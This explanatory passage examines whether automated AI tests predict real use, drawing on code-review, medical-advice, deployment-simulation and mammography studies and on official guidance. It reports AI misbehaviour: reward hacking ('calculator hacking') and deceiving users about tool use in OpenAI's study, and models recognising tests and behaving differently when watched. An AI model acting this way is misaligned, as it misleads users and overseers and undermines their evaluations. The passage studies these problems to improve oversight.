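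The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write more acceptable code. The study is better evidence about the benchmark than about the limits of AI, because the tests don't check whether code is readable, whichever model writes it.

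An average score can also hide how consistently a system performs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes this problem in response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and gave each agent every task five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in another, and rewording the instructions could change the result.

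Two mushroom chatbots could each answer 90% of questions correctly but differ in how easily their errors can be contained. If one is always wrong about puffballs and only about puffballs, the company can block questions about them. If the other makes its mistakes on different questions each time, the company has no fixed set of questions to block.

Researchers at Princeton University found that accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

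### Medical advice with real people

A test can measure a relevant skill under conditions that make the task too easy. For example, a medical exam question gives all the important symptoms, but a patient has to work out which ones to mention.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

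Participants imagined they were the patient. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
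| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right course of action about as often as those with a chatbot, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost both when people described their symptoms and when they read the models' suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description. People then had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, and people's final lists were hardly better, at 39%.

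The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Neither of the automated tests predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The simulated patients did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none. How often they named the right conditions was unrelated to how often real people did.

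The trial took place in 2024, and today's models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also healthy people playing a part, so results might differ for someone who is ill and frightened. But a newer model's higher exam score would not show that the problem is gone, because the older models already did well on exam questions.

### Replaying real conversations

Real user conversations make a test more realistic, and OpenAI has measured how well such a test predicts a model's behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, much as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks. GPT-5 checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. The share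 of replies showing each kind was the forecast of how often it would occur after release. Once the new model was released, GPT-5 checked its real conversations in the same way.

The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, predicted it 54% of the time.

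This is strong evidence that realistic conditions make an automated test more informative. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many rates hardly changed. For the rates that changed most, the simulation's forecasts were better in eight of 11 cases.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. They predicted that it would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real environments, including their tools, caused most of the largest errors. Changes in what users asked for mattered less. A test that uses real messages can therefore still misrepresent the conditions of use.

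The apparent accuracy of the forecasts also depends on the grader, GPT-5. If it fails to detect a kind of misbehaviour, that misbehaviour will be missing from both the forecast and the measured rate, and the two will agree. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

### Grading and behaviour outside the test

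Automated graders make mistakes, and different graders often make the same ones. How serious an error is depends on what the evaluation is for. A grader that is too strict makes a good system look worse than it is. OpenAI notes that programming benchmarks can be too strict because their tests often come from open-source projects, where programmers wrote them to check one particular solution. A different solution may fail even if it works. Before a release, a grader that is too lenient is usually more dangerous, since it passes answers that could hurt someone.

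Wrong answer keys also distort tests of whether a system knows when to ask for help. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when its answer is marked wrong. The Princeton researchers found that removing faulty items from a customer-service benchmark improved nearly every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures.

Models can also recognise many tests, and there is evidence that this changes their behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 independent experts, warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release as a result. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test in replayed conversations about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in ordinary evaluations. Replayed conversations therefore help evaluators test everyday behaviour. They help less with extreme situations,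 such as a request for help with a weapon, because these are rare in ordinary conversations and evaluators still have to invent most of them.

### Rare failures

If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of getting through 1,000 trials without a failure is about 5%, and it is lower at higher failure rates. With 95% confidence, 1,000 trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow about 3,000 failures per million uses.

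| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the trials cannot show this. One failure in the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

The limit also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader detects every failure. Suppose the 1,000 questions are 100 variations on each of ten scenarios, and results on any two variations of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The questions then provide about as much information as 92 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 3%. If the questions are independent but the grader detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

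Evaluators can learn more from a test by focusing on the questions where a mistake would do the most harm. If one in 1,000 questions from foragers is about a deadly species, 1,000 trials on such questions with no dangerous answers put the upper limit for dangerous answers about these species at about three per million questions of all kinds. As with any generated test, the company needs data from real use to know how common these questions are.

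A low limit also gives little protection against someone trying to make the system fail, since that person can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

### How much failure is acceptable

No score can show that a failure rate is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm a failure does and on what people would otherwise use. The Princeton researchers suggest that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

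*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in which researchers set a standard in advance and then measured what happened to patients. They randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, according to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

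The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. The researchers tested whether AI-supported screening was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin, in this case 20%.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
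| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the standard. The confidence interval also includes no reduction, although the news site ecancer reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. Roughly 82 women had interval cancers with AI, and roughly 93 had them without it. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size could not settle whether AI made them less common.

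The benefits were clearer in breast cancer screening, where radiologists using AI found a larger share of cancers without giving more false alarms. An earlier analysis found that they had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

The trial did not depend on most of the weak premises in the argument from test scores. Its participants were real patients, radiologists used the AI in their normal work, and later diagnoses revealed cancers that screening had missed. But the result applies to this way of using AI in Sweden, and might not hold in a hospital where the AI replaced both radiologists.

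It also took nearly five years, from the first women joining in April 2021 to the main results in January 2026. A company that releases a new chatbot every few months could not wait that long for each version. But trials with users need not all be on this scale. Bean and colleagues collected their data in under two months and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. That excludes the researchers' time and the cost of replacing some participants, but it is a small sum for a company that wants to offer medical advice to the public.

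### Where automated tests are enough

Automated tests are much better at showing that a system is unfit than that it is fit. If the mushroom chatbot tells a tester that a death cap is edible, the company has a reason to hold it back, however well it did on the other 999 questions. METR's results show the same asymmetry. Maintainers rejected about half of the code that passed the automated tests, but when they looked at failed code for 27 problems, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

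Tests are also good at catching regressions, which are faults an update introduces into something that used to work. Suppose an update to the chatbot corrects 60 of 2,000 saved answers but spoils 120 others. The net loss of 60 is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The company can learn this overnight and restore the old version. The questions do not have to represent real use perfectly, because both versions answered the same ones.

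Programs can cover far more cases than people can. A person who spent one minute reading each of the 1.3 million conversations in OpenAI's study would need more than ten years of full-time work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated tests may be particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. Without automated tests, a small company might not test its system at all.

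Human judgement is not a perfect standard either. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. And if the system turns out to be good, a long trial means people go without it in the meantime.

An automated test can be enough for release when errors do little harm and are quick to correct. Suppose a museum uses the mushroom classifier to sort 2,000 photographs, and an expert who is looking through them anyway needs ten seconds to correct each mistake. At 79% accuracy, the corrections take 70 minutes. If the test was misleading and the true accuracy is 70%, they take 100 minutes, which is only half an hour more. The test is enough here only because the expert sees the mistakes. If nobody checked the labels, even harmless errors could build up in the collection.

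### Evidence for development and for release

The six premises matter less for a development decision than for a release.

| Premise | To continue development | To release the system |
|---|---|---|
| Right thing measured | A related skill is often enough | The test must reflect what users need |
| Realistic conditions | All versions need the same conditions | Conditions must resemble actual use |
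| Correct grading | Errors that affect all versions equally do little harm | Errors distort the estimated failure rate |
| Same behaviour when untested | Matters mainly for comparisons of safety | Always matters |
| Rare failures covered | Can often wait | Tests must limit them as far as the stakes require |
| Acceptable failure rate | An improvement is enough | Someone must decide what users can tolerate |

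The distinction depends on where the system runs. An agent that works inside a company with access to its computers can do damage long before any public release. Developers would therefore need evidence as strong for internal use as for a release, even if they still regard the system as an experiment.

A developer can also limit a release to the uses that the evidence supports. The mushroom company might not have enough evidence to let its chatbot say whether a mushroom is safe to eat, but enough to let it explain how to make a spore print. The company would then have to test whether the chatbot refuses to answer questions about edibility, including when a user insists.

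### What official guidance asks for

In official guidance, automated tests are only one part of an evaluation. NIST, whose January 2026 draft guide is specifically about such tests, acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes automated tests as a useful baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. It suggests combining them in layers with other methods, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people with a task.

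In a pilot of its ARIA programme, NIST (2025) tried a layered evaluation that combined tests of the models, red-teaming, and field testing with human users, and used the judgements of both experts and users. NIST considers tests of the model alone insufficient. They are easier to scale, but a document on the programme describes fixed benchmarks as only "loose proxies" for how people behave when they interact with a system.

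A broader draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluation, starting from what they need to know about a system in its intended use. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, reports that the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. It also warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. For example, if the mushroom company rewarded its engineers for the score on one set of questions, they might improve those answers and little else.

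NIST's guidance is voluntary. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has more force because it is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that, for the most advanced models, the code covers evaluations, risk assessment and reduction, information security, and serious incident reporting. The code also explicitly requires monitoring after release, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

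The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that an appendix to the code also requires the evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results under test conditions carry over to the real world. The medical exam questions in Bean and colleagues' study lacked it. A developer who reports a benchmark score without evidence about real use would therefore have trouble meeting the requirement.

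### What developers require of themselves

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks commonly start with tests for dangerous abilities. If a model has one, the company adds safeguards and then assesses the remaining risk. Some companies write a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and many use red-teaming to inform the decision.

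| Developer | Requirement in its framework |
|---|---|
| Meta | Does not release a model that reaches its "High" risk level |
| Amazon | Does not release a model above a critical threshold to the public without suitable safeguards |
| G42 | At its third of four levels, uses red-teaming and releases the model in phases |
| Naver | Monitors low-risk systems after release, and may restrict riskier ones to authorised users |
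| NVIDIA | At its highest risk score, requires approval by an independent committee |

Developers have sometimes acted on uncertain results. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Adding safeguards before there is proof of danger is right if a test can miss what a model can do.

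However, the frameworks rarely state how much risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts them with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical limits on risk are normal. xAI and Magic do set numerical thresholds, but these are benchmark scores at which the company has to take more care, rather than limits on how often the system may harm people. Outsiders can also do little to check whether companies follow their frameworks, since no standardised external audits exist.

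### Staged release and monitoring

Releasing a system in stages can reveal failures that the tests missed. Suppose a developer first lets a small group of people use a new model and checks their first 20,000 conversations. At the rate of calculator hacking seen in practice, about seven of them would contain it, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 1,000. The developer would soon learn that the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was too low.

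Staged release exposes the first users to the faults it reveals, so it suits failures that do little lasting harm. If the mushroom chatbot recommended a deadly species at the same rate, seven people would receive that advice in the first stage. The company would have to find such a fault before release, or have an expert check every answer about whether a mushroom is edible.

Monitoring also has to continue after the last stage. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that real use can produce failures that testers did not anticipate, for instance when someone invents a new kind of attack. Other harms develop too slowly for a short test to detect. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the example of users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over several months.

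In practice, monitoring is often missing. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites figures indicating that fewer than half of organisations, and only 9% of small firms, actively monitor the AI systems they use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Only 9% of AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release. Guidance is also incomplete. NIST (2026) reviewed the subject through three workshops and a literature survey, and heard repeated calls for advice on how to run field studies and track incidents.
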